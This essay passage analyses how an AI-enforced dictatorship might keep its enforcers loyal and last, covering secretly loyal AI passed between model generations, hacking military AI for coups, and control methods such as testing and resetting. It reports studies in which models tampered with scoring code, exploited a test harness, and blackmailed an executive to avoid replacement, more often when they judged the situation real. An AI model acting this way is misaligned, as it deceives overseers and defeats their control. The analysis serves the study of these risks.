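All these instruments assume that the ruler must govern people whose preferences he did not choose. MacAskill thinks a dictator with advanced AI could eventually have subjects who were designed to support him. Most beings created from then on will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose what they want, and parents or governments might one day choose the preferences of human children too. He therefore thinks that the usual picture of dystopia, in which much of the population secretly hates the regime, is less likely than one in which people endorse their leader because someone designed them to. A ruler who knew that his citizens would never rebel would not need to watch them, so his dictatorship need not be totalitarian.

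This would reduce the enforcement burden more than anything else discussed so far, but it requires the design to be extraordinarily reliable. If it failed in one citizen in a million, a population of 8 billion would contain 8,000 potential rebels. To expect fewer than one, the ruler would need a failure rate below one in 8 billion. The design would also have to last, since citizens who learn and argue may drift away from the values they began with.

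MacAskill expects that advanced AI could greatly extend human lives, so the ruler couldn't count on the people alive when he took power to die off. He would have to watch them, exclude them from anything important or alter their minds by force. He would also have to prevent anyone else from creating people or AI systems with different values. He might eventually stop watching ordinary citizens, but he would have to keep watching anyone able to create new people or AI systems.

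If the ruler managed all of this, his citizens would sincerely support him, so he would have perceived legitimacy and would hardly need threats. It is much more doubtful that he would have their consent, because agreement normally counts as consent only if the person could have refused, and he chose their values so that they wouldn't.

A defender could answer that nobody chooses their first values. Parents, schools and churches teach children to be loyal, and most people still count a patriotic adult's vote as a real one. But an ordinary upbringing exposes children to many influences and often fails to instill the intended values, as when a priest's son becomes an atheist. Parents and teachers can also rarely make it impossible for children to reject what they are taught, and they rarely seek lifelong approval for their own rule.

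One way to judge a designed citizen's support for her ruler is to ask whether she would withdraw it if he began to govern badly. If he designed her to judge rulers fairly, her support is some evidence that he deserves it, and looks more like consent. If she would support him whatever he did, her support shows only that the design worked. A ruler who wants to stop monitoring his citizens and still be certain they will never rebel needs citizens whose support is unconditional, because anyone able to judge him fairly might one day decide against him.

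## Keeping the enforcers loyal

A ruler needs obedient enforcers from his first day in power, even if he might wait generations for citizens designed to support him. Enforcers hold the weapons and read the surveillance reports, so they can hurt him far more than any dissident can. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (2012), by the political scientist Milan Svolik, begins with David Hume's remark that a sultan or an emperor might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

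By Svolik's count, soldiers had a direct or indirect part in about 30% of authoritarian governments between 1946 and 2008. In Latin America, they helped install or remove roughly two-thirds of leaders. But the communist dictatorships of Eastern Europe kept firm control of their armies for most of their existence, so human rulers have sometimes controlled their soldiers without AI.

### Soldiers who can name their price

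*Contracting on Violence* (Svolik, 2013) argues that whether an army intervenes in politics depends on what the ruler needs it for. In Svolik's account, a dictator has to deter challenges from the people he excludes from power. If they mount a mass, organised and potentially violent challenge, only the military can defeat it. The generals know this and use their position to demand more independence for the armed forces and a say in policy. The two sides reach a compromise, and the military threatens to intervene if the dictator departs from it.

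The more likely an uprising is to topple a dictator, the more he should be willing to concede to the army for stopping it. Suppose, for illustration, that staying in power is worth 100 to him and the army can reliably stop an uprising. If the uprising would otherwise have a 30% chance of toppling him, he should be willing to give up as much as 30 for the army's help. If the chance were 80%, he should be willing to give up as much as 80. He may bargain the generals down, but a ruler whom most people reject starts from a weak position. He also has trouble making his promises believable, because once the army has crushed the uprising he would like to take the concessions back, and no court can stop him. The generals therefore have good reason to keep the means of removing him.

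*Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models a ruler who relies on a security agency, such as a secret police force, to stop opponents from organising. The agency can serve itself through "politics", using its influence to take a share of what the ruler gets from power, or through "corruption", making money without reducing the ruler's share, for example by taking bribes from smugglers.

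In the model, the ruler and the agency both do better, and the ruler is more likely to survive, when politics is the agency's only option than when it can also choose corruption. This holds even though the corruption costs the ruler nothing directly. Dragu and Przeworski conclude that opportunities for corruption distort the agency's incentives to prevent threats. One plausible reason is that officers who live off the ruler's revenue lose that income if he falls, but they could collect bribes from smugglers under any government. The model's result is theoretical and doesn't measure how often corruption has brought a dictator down.

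Agency problems also make the cost of enforcement hard to infer from a budget. In *Strength in Numbers*, Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) use another formal model to show that higher security spending can coincide with a weaker capacity to repress when corruption and similar problems are getting worse. Officials can also withhold effort. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) points out that some of them know better than the ruler which protests their usual tactics can't control. This knowledge makes them more effective but also gives them an opportunity to defy orders. An official who sympathises with a crowd can presumably report that nothing would have dispersed it.

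### What changes when machines do the enforcing

AI enforcers would need electricity, chips and repairs, but no wages, pensions or cabinet seats. If they pursued only the ruler's goals, the bargaining that Svolik describes and the bribes would disappear. The people who supplied and maintained the machines might still overcharge him.

A ruler with enough capable AI could also replace everyone who might refuse his orders, including the allies who had helped him take power, and his subjects would lose the protection such refusals have given them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, and in 1973 the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than carry out President Nixon's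 order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him.

Davidson and colleagues call AI systems singularly loyal if they openly obey one person or a small group. They don't expect this to happen by default, since many people will press for military and government AI to obey the law. But they describe how it could happen without anyone planning a coup. In their scenario, a government hurries to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a foreign rival. Its engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will carry out the head of state's illegal orders.

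Writing a better rule is hard because the courts and the president may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and an AI system may know too little about recent events to judge. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems will by default have much less context than people and will be easier to fool. A head of state could exploit this by giving his robots a false account of what parliament had done. His enemies could also deceive the robots, so a ruler whose army obeys without question depends on whoever controls the information it receives.

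Whether replacing human enforcers with AI removes a check on power depends partly on how developers design the AI. They could train it to refuse to help with a coup, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. But someone who already ruled the world would have a strong reason to train it to comply.

### Loyal to someone else

When AI systems are openly loyal, everyone at least knows whom they obey. An AI system could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve the institution that runs it while advancing another person's interests. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this from a simpler backdoor that makes a system misbehave in response to a few chosen inputs. A secretly loyal system would pursue that person's interests flexibly, in situations nobody had foreseen.

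The leaders of AI companies are probably best placed to create AI with hidden loyalties. A chief executive who has replaced his researchers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to the one it helps build, and so on, until an army buys robots descended from the original systems. The first loyalty is the hardest to insert because other AI systems or human staff might notice and object, but after that the systems building each new generation are already loyal to him.

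AI systems that can conceal hidden loyalties from auditors remain a forecast. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged the deception in existing systems to be basic and easy to discover. They expect hidden loyalties to become more sophisticated, and worry that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its models and data. Detection will also improve, and auditors may find evidence of the plot in the training data.

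A ruler who relied on AI enforcers would have to worry about secret loyalties as much as a democracy would. He probably wouldn't have trained the systems himself, and if they all descended from one model, a single act of treachery could turn them all against him. Hadshar adds in *Extreme power concentration* that someone with a large enough lead in hacking could break into many military AI systems at once and disable them or use them in a coup. The attacker might not need most of the army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country when they could persuade other forces not to intervene or prevent them from doing so.

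Some of the protections that Davidson and colleagues propose for democracies would also help a dictator. He could buy his military AI from several independent suppliers, have rival teams audit it, and secure it against tampering, even by senior executives. But a dictator by definition violates another of their recommendations, that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.

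The ruler could protect himself by requiring any three of five keyholders to approve major commands. If each keyholder has an independent 10% chance of joining a plot, the chance that at least three are plotters is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one trusted deputy held the only key. But any three keyholders could then block the ruler's orders. This would restore some of the bargaining power that made human generals dangerous, though he would have to satisfy five people instead of an army.

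### When the ruler dies

Enforcers may also have to decide whom to obey when a dictator dies. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that abolishing ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only four more years. The two claims are compatible because most dictators lose power before old age can remove them, but when a stable party survives its leader, the next one may want something different.

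AI enforcers needn't age, and the ruler can store copies of them in many places. Better medicine might keep him alive too, but he could still die in an accident. If his enforcers obey him personally, they need instructions for what to do after his death. Naming an heir gives the heir a motive to hasten that death. If the ruler names nobody, whoever reaches the control systems first may take over the world. He could tell the machines to follow his recorded wishes forever, but then nobody would have the authority to correct them if those wishes turned out badly.

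Each time the ruler replaces his machines with a better model, he has to make sure that the new enforcers are as loyal as the old ones. If he has old systems train the new ones, they can pass on any hidden disloyalty, as in the chief executive's plot. If he uses human engineers instead, he has to trust them.

### Safeguards against value drift

AI systems that start out loyal might not stay loyal. Value drift is a gradual change in an agent's or institution's goals away from its original ones. Enforcers have to keep learning about the world to be useful. If AI systems store their goals as people seem to, spread across many habits and intuitions, this learning could occasionally change those goals.

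*AGI and Lock-in* describes ways an institution could guard against this, all of which preserve the goals that the systems start with. The ruler must therefore first solve the alignment problem, which means building AI that reliably tries to do what he intends. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face a fairly easy version of this problem, because human-level AI would be enough and, with no competitors allowed, the institution could spend years studying each system by slow and expensive methods. A ruler who is still racing for a decisive lead doesn't have those years, and must trust the AI that wins it for him before he can study it as thoroughly.

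**Error correction** protects stored goals from hardware faults. The institution keeps several copies of the data, repeats each stage of a computation on different machines, and uses the majority result. Extra copies reduce the error rate exponentially, so the duplication needed grows slowly with the length of the computation. A computation of a trillion steps needs only about twice as much duplication as one of a million. The method assumes that the data are digital and that faults strike each copy independently, so some copies should be far apart. It does not prevent an AI system from processing every fact correctly and concluding that it should stop obeying.

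**Resetting** addresses that problem by returning a system to an earlier, well-tested version. The institution loses whatever the system has learned since. A drone that patrols a fence can be reset every day, but an AI investigator that has followed a conspiracy for months needs to remember the case. For such long jobs, copies that know less would supervise the experienced one and stop it from doing anything catastrophic. Resetting also assumes that the earlier version was loyal. If somebody had planted a secret loyalty in it, every reset would restore that loyalty.

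**Preserved originals** would settle the hardest cases. These are stored minds that understand the institution's founding goals, either specially trained AI systems or, if the technology arrives, digital emulations of the founders' brains. When an unprecedented decision comes up, the institution would start several fresh copies, explain the situation to each in a different way, and have them compare conclusions. If the answer depends on the order in which they heard the arguments, something has gone wrong. Because this process takes time and computing power, everyday systems would just try to do what the originals would recommend.

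The original copy of an emulated person may have to learn a great deal before it can judge a changed world. After absorbing three centuries of history, a copy of the founder may not want quite what the founder wanted, and it isn't obvious whether to call the difference drift or a sensible response to new facts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that copies of the same person could also come into conflict, since each would pursue its own happiness. A dictator who preserved himself this way might end up with several rivals who knew all his methods.

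Majority votes protect against random drift. If each of 11 copies independently has a 10% chance of drifting, the chance that six or more have drifted is about 0.03%. But if one question in ten involves an argument that misleads every copy, the vote goes wrong 10% of the time, however many copies take part. Giving the copies slightly different backgrounds makes it less likely that they will all fail together, but doesn't rule it out.

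**Testing** is meant to catch what the votes miss. Supervisors can put copies of an enforcer through simulated crises, including tempting chances to betray the institution, and examine the computations inside it. An enforcer that keeps trying to work out whether it is being tested should worry them. But some situations are easy to recognise and almost impossible to fake, so a disloyal system could behave perfectly until it met one. The institution would therefore have to supervise each system closely whenever that system faced a situation nobody could have tested. Human supervisors might approve such cases without checking them carefully, as analysts do with surveillance alerts, so the supervisors would probably have to be AI as well.

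Tests are most reliable when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test. A ruler could guarantee this by never improving his AI. But he may need better AI to stay ahead of outlaws, and each improvement gives him enforcers that his existing ones are less able to check. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest improving in small steps, having several testers use extra computing time to check each decision of a slightly stronger system. They hope this would work, but nobody has shown that it would for AI capable of running an army. They also warn that testing and resetting human minds like this would be seriously unethical, and that AI systems might be capable of being harmed too.

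An institution that still feared drift could **avoid dangerous questions**. If an argument reliably unsettled its AI systems, it could build simpler systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the rest, accepting mediocre decisions wherever the argument mattered. It could even stop all philosophical inquiry, by both its subjects and its machines, or halt technological progress so that no unfamiliar dilemmas arose. This would need little computing, but the institution would give up whatever it might have discovered, including mistakes in its own values. If it halted technological progress too early, it might also be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

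Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope that few institutions would want to halt philosophy. They also allow that institutions that kept philosophising might all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. If so, only institutions that refused to inquire could keep distinctive values forever. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, though they admit that they have no argument ruling out every source. That seems a fair judgement about an institution with time, money and no rivals, but it is much less informative about one that has just seized power.

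### Enforcers that nobody can punish

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure. A disloyal officer can be imprisoned, and fear of prison deters many of his colleagues from disloyalty. Veitch argues that an AI agent can't meaningfully be tried or imprisoned, doesn't respond to threats as people do, and may move or copy itself very quickly. It also lacks the honour, sacrifice and devotion to the cause that strong states depend on. It can imitate these qualities, but such "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in human terms.

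He adds two dangers. The open networks that authoritarian governments exploit to attack other countries also let hackers and hostile AI agents attack those governments. Automation leaves more citizens redundant and angry, while governments that justify themselves by economic growth remain exposed to booms and crashes. Angry citizens would be a serious problem for a government that still needed human soldiers, but much less of one for a ruler who could rely on machines instead.

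Veitch is right that machines remove a second line of defence against disloyalty. A person who feels no duty to obey may still obey for the benefits or out of fear. If an AI enforcer has the wrong goals, the ruler may have nothing to offer it or threaten it with. Some AI systems might behave well to avoid deletion, but they would betray the ruler as soon as they could do so safely.

Still, a ruler needs AI enforcers to be reliable more than he needs them to be devoted. He can also inspect, copy, reset and delete an AI system, which no dictator could do to a human officer. The disagreement is about whether alignment is achievable. Veitch assumes that autonomous AI will develop in unpredictable and "unalignable" ways, and offers a legal and philosophical argument rather than technical evidence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that enough time and effort would probably solve the problem.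 Veitch's warning applies much more to governments that rush to adopt AI they don't understand than to a ruler who has already learned to control it.

### Agents that overstepped their instructions

In tests in 2024 and 2025, AI models did not reliably behave as their developers intended. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a cybersecurity test whose target had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the testing system and used it to get the answer anyway. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several leading models had cheated on programming and research tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that scored them. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. Some blackmailed an executive who planned to replace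 them, and explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

The models that cheated on their tasks did so to get a good result, and showed no sign of seeking power. But a ruler could still lose a great deal if his enforcers went too far in carrying out their orders, for instance by attacking a neighbour he was trying to placate. An enforcer that tampered with its own scoring would also make his information about its performance worthless.

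Anthropic's experiment also points to a weakness in testing as a safeguard. Its own model Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. If a ruler's AI enforcers behaved like this, inspections would make them seem more loyal than they were.

These results don't establish what later systems will do. Anthropic designed its scenarios to leave the models few good options, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models also came from companies that were competing to build more capable ones, whereas a dominant institution could use older, slower systems that it had studied for years. Alignment methods may improve, though later systems may become better at hiding their intentions. The rate of misbehaviour in such tests depends heavily on how researchers set them up, so a ruler couldn't use it to predict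 how often systems would fail in practice. Someone who took power with systems like these would be wise to leave human soldiers in charge of the most dangerous weapons, and would then have to bargain with those soldiers as earlier dictators did.

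## How much enforcement is needed, and whether it ever ends

A ruler with loyal enforcers still has to decide whether they should control almost everything people do or stop only the few acts that could end his rule. He also has to consider whether they can ever stand down, because an apparatus that must run for a million years has many chances to fail or change its purpose.

### A total order and a minimal one

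The most extreme form of enforcement would give every person a loyal AI watcher. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that nobody could then do the ruling institution serious harm, because overthrowing it would probably take a long series of visibly dangerous actions. If a plot needed 20 such actions and the watchers had a 20% chance of noticing each, about 1% of plots would escape notice. The institution could also learn from every mistake it discovered.

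Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a much smaller effort would probably be enough. A minimal order would stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a power strong enough to compete with it, or leaving for parts of space it doesn't govern, where they could build a civilisation that might one day threaten it. People could otherwise publish, worship, trade and organise as they liked. They call this part of their argument speculative, because it is harder to guess the least control that would work than to show that some amount would.

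Some of the three prohibitions would be harder to enforce than others. Anyone hoping to hold out against a dominant institution would need an enormous arsenal, which even light surveillance should reveal. The prohibition on weapons would be the hardest to enforce, because if a few people in a small laboratory could cause worldwide destruction, the ruler might have to watch every small laboratory. A short list of forbidden acts can therefore require a great deal of surveillance. The ruler might put a camera in every home to prevent engineered plagues and never punish anyone for anything else the cameras recorded.

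A society that chose its own government would need protection from the same plagues. If that protection would cost any society 0.8% of its output and the imposed order spends 1% in total, imposing the order costs only the remaining 0.2%. But an imposed order may well have to spend more for the same protection, because people who reject it are less likely to report a suspicious neighbour.

A minimal order could also let people change the system by voting. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might be stable against everything except a few sources of change that it endorses, such as elections or moral reflection. Its machines would defeat a coup but carry out the result of a vote. The value of this depends on what voters may decide. The order resembles a constitutional state with unusually powerful police if voters can replace the ruler and rewrite everything except the three prohibitions,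 but not if the ruler chooses what they vote on.

People would also depend more on voting than they do today, because they couldn't emigrate. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute argues that a world government would worsen voter ignorance, which is already a problem in national democracies.

### Whether a narrow apparatus would stay narrow

To suppress forbidden AI indefinitely, a ruler needs to see into private places, find small groups that are hiding, and overpower them. Silencing critics requires the same abilities, so a system that could suppress AI for centuries could probably also be used against critics.

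Caplan worries that fear of catastrophes such as pandemics or dangerous AI could lead governments to adopt policies, such as widespread surveillance, that totalitarians could easily take over. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* takes this danger seriously and lists the gradual corruption of well-meant international institutions as one route to lasting tyranny. It also accepts that strong institutions might be necessary to prevent the catastrophes, and leaves open how to weigh one risk against the other.

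Cost would do little to stop a ruler from extending surveillance from weapons to opinions. At the hypothetical price given earlier, watching everyone through wearable cameras costs $140 per person a year. If that system already transcribes speech, having a language model check the transcripts for political criticism would add between 73 cents and $36.50. The lower figure is about half of 1% of the original cost.

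The prohibitions could also come to cover more groups. A rebel army is clearly a competing power, but a church with a billion members and its own AI systems might be one too, and so might a trade union able to shut down a continent's power supply. Someone has to decide which groups count, and a nervous official will tend to interpret the prohibitions broadly.

A ruler with a loyal robot army has little to fear from critics, which is the best reason to expect him to limit enforcement. That reason no longer holds if he allows real elections, because critics could then help vote him out. The right to vote, which does more than anything else to make a minimal order acceptable, would therefore give the people running that order a reason to expand what it enforces.

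Even a small risk of expansion adds up over time. If each decade brings a 5% chance that whoever runs the apparatus adds a permanent power, the chance of at least one such power is 40% after a century and 99.4% after a millennium. If later governments instead have a 20% chance per decade of repealing the power whenever it exists, it would be in force only about a fifth of the time in the long run. Over long periods, then, the ability to reverse an expansion matters more than the good intentions of the people who built the system.

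### Divided control, oversight and expiry dates

One reply from defenders of a narrow order is to divide control of the apparatus. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends requiring several independent authorisations before military AI systems take extreme actions. A surveillance system could work similarly, with one body running the cameras, another approving searches and a third commanding the police. This should help against conspicuous abuses, such as an order to storm parliament, but less against quiet ones, since an analyst reading a critic's messages doesn't look extreme. Hadshar also warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

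AI could also oversee the enforcers. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a constitution that an AGI understands and aims to enforce. Every military and police system would obey the constitution, and a preserved original of the AGI would check that later versions still followed it. MacAskill compares consulting the original to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Such a constitution could require the surveillance system to look only for weapons and delete everything else. It would bind officials who wanted to collect more, provided the AI systems enforcing it kept their original values. But it would also preserve the drafters' mistakes, and if people could amend it, anyone who wanted wider powers would try to take control of the amendment process.

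If enforcement powers had expiry dates, people would have to decide again whether they were still needed. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, proposes short commitments that people can renew once they know more. The country leading in AI might pause its most advanced development for one month, then decide whether to pause for another. Or it might invite every country to a convention with a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, and the delegates might agree on a temporary one that lasted a year. Jacob Watts, commenting on the post, replied that a world could also slide into lock-in through commitments of growing length, first for a month and then for a year. A renewal vote is a safeguard only if voters could realistically refuse, and they may not be able to if the officials who want the powers are also their only source of information about the threat.

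Expiry dates make more sense for powers than for prohibitions. If a ban on plague weapons had to be renewed every year, and each renewal had a 1% chance of failing because of deadlock or carelessness, the chance of at least one lapse in a century would be about 63%. It would be safer to make the ban permanent and put expiry dates on the powers to search homes or store recordings.

All these replies require the ruler to give up some control. States that set up an order by treaty might do that to reassure one another, but a conqueror has less reason to, and nobody could force him to.

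### The arithmetic of lasting

If the risk of overthrow is the same every year, the chance that an order survives t years is

(1 − p)^t

where p is the yearly risk. A risk of 1% sounds low, but it leaves a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a millennium. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk has to be near 7 in 10 million.

| Yearly risk of overthrow | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
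|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | practically zero |
| 7 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

The higher the required chance of survival, the shorter the period over which an order can meet it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same mathematics to software agents working on long tasks, and notes that the period with an 80% chance of success is about a third as long as the period with a 50% chance. An order with an even chance of lasting a million years therefore has an 80% chance of lasting roughly 320,000 years.

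Natural disasters, as well as rebels, could end a million-year order. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. That is about one in a million a year, which already exceeds the 7 in 10 million that such an order could tolerate. The order would therefore have to withstand disasters that could wipe out present-day humanity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could, because the main danger from an asteroid or supervolcano is dust that blocks the sun for years, and AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

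### Why the risk wouldn't stay constant

Some historical evidence supports treating the risk as constant. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the lifetimes of empires over more than three millennia fit a pattern in which an old empire is no more or less likely to collapse than a young one. The sample was 41 empires, which lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. That average corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.45%, and a ruler who wanted an even chance of lasting a million years would need a yearly risk about 6,600 times lower.

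Larger datasets show different patterns. Researchers writing on the website Resilience report that the risk of a state ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high. *Cliophysics*, a study of political stability in Africa, finds that in some countries the risk follows a U shape: it is high while a new government faces unrest, falls once dissidents join the political system or lose their following, and rises again as the government loses legitimacy. An AI-enforced order might well start with a similarly high risk, since its ruler would be least secure while he still depended on human soldiers and hadn't yet tested his machines.

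The causes of past collapses might not apply to a world order. Caplan, quoting his own book chapter on Econlib (2005), observed that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, that China relaxed after Mao's death, and that Hitler's supposed thousand-year Reich fell to military defeat in less than thirteen years. He asked whether totalitarian regimes had to be short-lived or had just been unlucky. An order with no foreign enemies, and with enforcers that outlived its founder, would not face the causes in these examples. It could still collapse in ways that no past empire could, such as through a fault shared by all its enforcers.

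Observers also wouldn't know the true risk, and averaging the possible risks would mislead them. Suppose they give a 90% chance that an order has a yearly risk of 1%, and a 10% chance that its risk is one in 10 million. The order then has a 9% chance of lasting a million years, because it might have the lower risk, but a constant yearly risk equal to the average, about 0.9%, would make that almost impossible. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* makes a related criticism of constant rates, that they don't treat a long record of survival as evidence of further survival. In this example, the chance that the order has the lower risk rises from 10% to 23% if it lasts a century, and to more than 99.9% if it lasts a millennium.

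### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler can build lasting control in stages, without first planning for a million years. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make themselves secure for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone had the technology to rule forever. The group's control might also expand over time, from securing only its hold on office to fixing particular laws or values.

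*AGI and Lock-in* gives several reasons why such a process would be easy to start. The ruler could begin without all the resources and technology that stability would require, and without knowing exactly what he wanted to preserve. AGI might also speed up social and technological change so much that leaders would need unusual stability just to stay alive and in office for a normal lifetime.

In MacAskill's example, the first period lasts a decade and each later period is twice as long as the one before, so 7 periods last 1,270 years and 17 last about 1.3 million. If the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each period, they have a 48% chance of completing 7 and a 17% chance of completing 17. Their risk of failing is about 1% a year in the first decade. If it stayed at that level, they would have almost no chance of lasting a millennium.

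Longer periods alone don't make the order permanent. If every period carries a 10% chance of failure, the order will almost certainly fall eventually, even though the yearly risk keeps halving. But if the chance per period also halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the order has an 81% chance of never falling. The leaders therefore have to remove sources of danger faster than the lengthening periods expose them to new ones.

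### What could end the need for enforcement

At technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented all the major technologies, a ruler would no longer have to worry that someone might discover an unforeseen weapon. MacAskill expects the rate of change to slow well before then, as fewer inventions remain. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant coalition with unlimited loyal agents could be secure even earlier, since a new technology is unlikely to help a powerless faction enough to overtake the coalition.

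Technological maturity would not remove the weapons already invented. The ruler could stop looking for people who might build them if each weapon had a cheap and reliable defence. Otherwise, he would have to keep looking for as long as anyone could make a weapon that lacked one, and designing it might by then take very little computing.

If people accepted the order as legitimate, it would need less enforcement, since willing citizens need little pressure and citizens designed to agree might need none. Legitimacy would help least in preventing attacks with weapons of mass destruction, because even one holdout in a million is too many. It could still help indirectly if willing citizens reported holdouts, or if fewer people became desperate enough to join them.

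*AGI and Lock-in* notes that unauthorised space travel would probably stop being dangerous once the institution had sent out its own settlers and controlled all reachable resources, because people who left would find nowhere to build a rival base. The institution could then lift its ban on departures, but it would still need its ban on weapons.

### New technology and distant settlements

A ruler who stops enforcement too early might have to resume it. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that Japan, while fairly isolated, almost completely suppressed guns for a time. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government rearmed, presumably because it feared a conflict with well-armed outsiders. A worldwide order would face no outsiders, but it could still encounter a technology that its ruler had wrongly thought impossible.

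Settling space would create new outsiders. MacAskill estimates that the sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots able to build an industrial base. If he is right, people might start a rival civilisation with a single illegal launch, so the ruler has a reason to claim the territory first.

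A ruler can't govern distant space settlements as he governs Earth. If a settlement 50 light years away rebels, the news takes 50 years to arrive and a fleet takes at least another 50 to get there, so the rebels have at least a century to prepare. The ruler would have to send loyal enforcers with the settlers and hope that they stayed loyal. With 1,000 settlements, each with a 0.1% chance of ever breaking away, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

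MacAskill thinks star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. A small breakaway settlement couldn't conquer its neighbours, but the ruler couldn't reconquer it either, so he would keep most of the galaxy and have to live alongside the rebels permanently. If attack were easier, he could defeat the rebels, but they could also destroy him.

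Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more optimistic about keeping distant settlements faithful to the institution's values. They suggest that each expedition carry an error-corrected copy of those values and a procedure, fixed in advance, for settling differences with other expeditions. An institution whose only goal was to outlast Earth could also stay in a few nearby systems, where messages take a few years. It would then have to police departures from those systems for as long as there was empty space worth settling.

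They think alien civilisations are the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise locked-in order, though the models they cite suggest that humanity won't see one for billions of years. Leaving aliens out, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years.

### How likely is a lasting tyranny?

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1% by multiplying three guesses about roughly the next century. It gives a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody will then try to establish it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed, which results in 0.3%. Raising the last guess to 50% would raise the result to about 3%.

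Caplan gave a higher estimate in a passage he repeated on Econlib (2008), putting the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. Most of the gap comes from the longer window, since the 0.3% risk would add up to about 3% if it recurred in each of ten centuries. This comparison is rough, because the risk probably won't be the same in every century and 80,000 Hours's estimate is for a regime lasting many millennia.

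Neither figure rests on much data, and Caplan's predates AI systems that can follow a conversation. His conditional estimates are more useful here. He puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall during the next thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one. These numbers imply that he gave a single world state at most a one-in-five chance of arising, since a higher chance would by itself push his overall estimate above 5%. An AI-enforced world order would already have created a single state, or something close to it, so the 25% estimate is more relevant for people living under such an order.

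## What enforcement does to freedom

How much freedom people would lose under an AI-enforced order would depend on what the ruler forbade and on what counts as freedom. If freedom means the absence of interference, a restrained ruler would take very little of it. But some philosophers define freedom as not being subject to someone else's unchecked power. By that definition, people would lose a great deal of freedom as soon as nobody could remove the ruler, even if he never gave an order.

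### What people would lose

The minimal order described earlier stops people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a competing power or leaving for ungoverned space. A total order would regulate anything the ruler cared about.

| What people lose | Minimal order | Total order |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Machines may watch homes and laboratories, but act only on signs of a forbidden weapon or rival AI | An AI watcher follows each person and may act on anything |
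| Association | People may form any group that couldn't become a competing power | Groups need the ruler's permission |
| Powerful computers | Nobody may own more than a fixed amount of computing power without a licence | People use only machines that the ruler controls |
| Research | No work on weapons of mass destruction or advanced AI | Only work that the ruler approves |
| Exit | No unauthorised departures for unclaimed space | No departures, and perhaps no travel without permission |

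Most people would hardly notice some of these losses, since few own a data centre, study dangerous pathogens or hope to leave the solar system. But everyone would notice the loss of privacy, since even a minimal order might need a camera in every home. In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. This would make the cameras less humiliating, but whoever runs the software could turn the blurring off.

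The ban on powerful computers would affect more people as training came to need fewer chips. At first it would affect a few companies. If requirements fell threefold a year, as in the earlier example, the ruler would be inspecting university departments within about three years and would have to restrict individual graphics cards within about seven. Someone who used a card only to edit films would then need a licence that the ruler could revoke.

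### Counting actual interference

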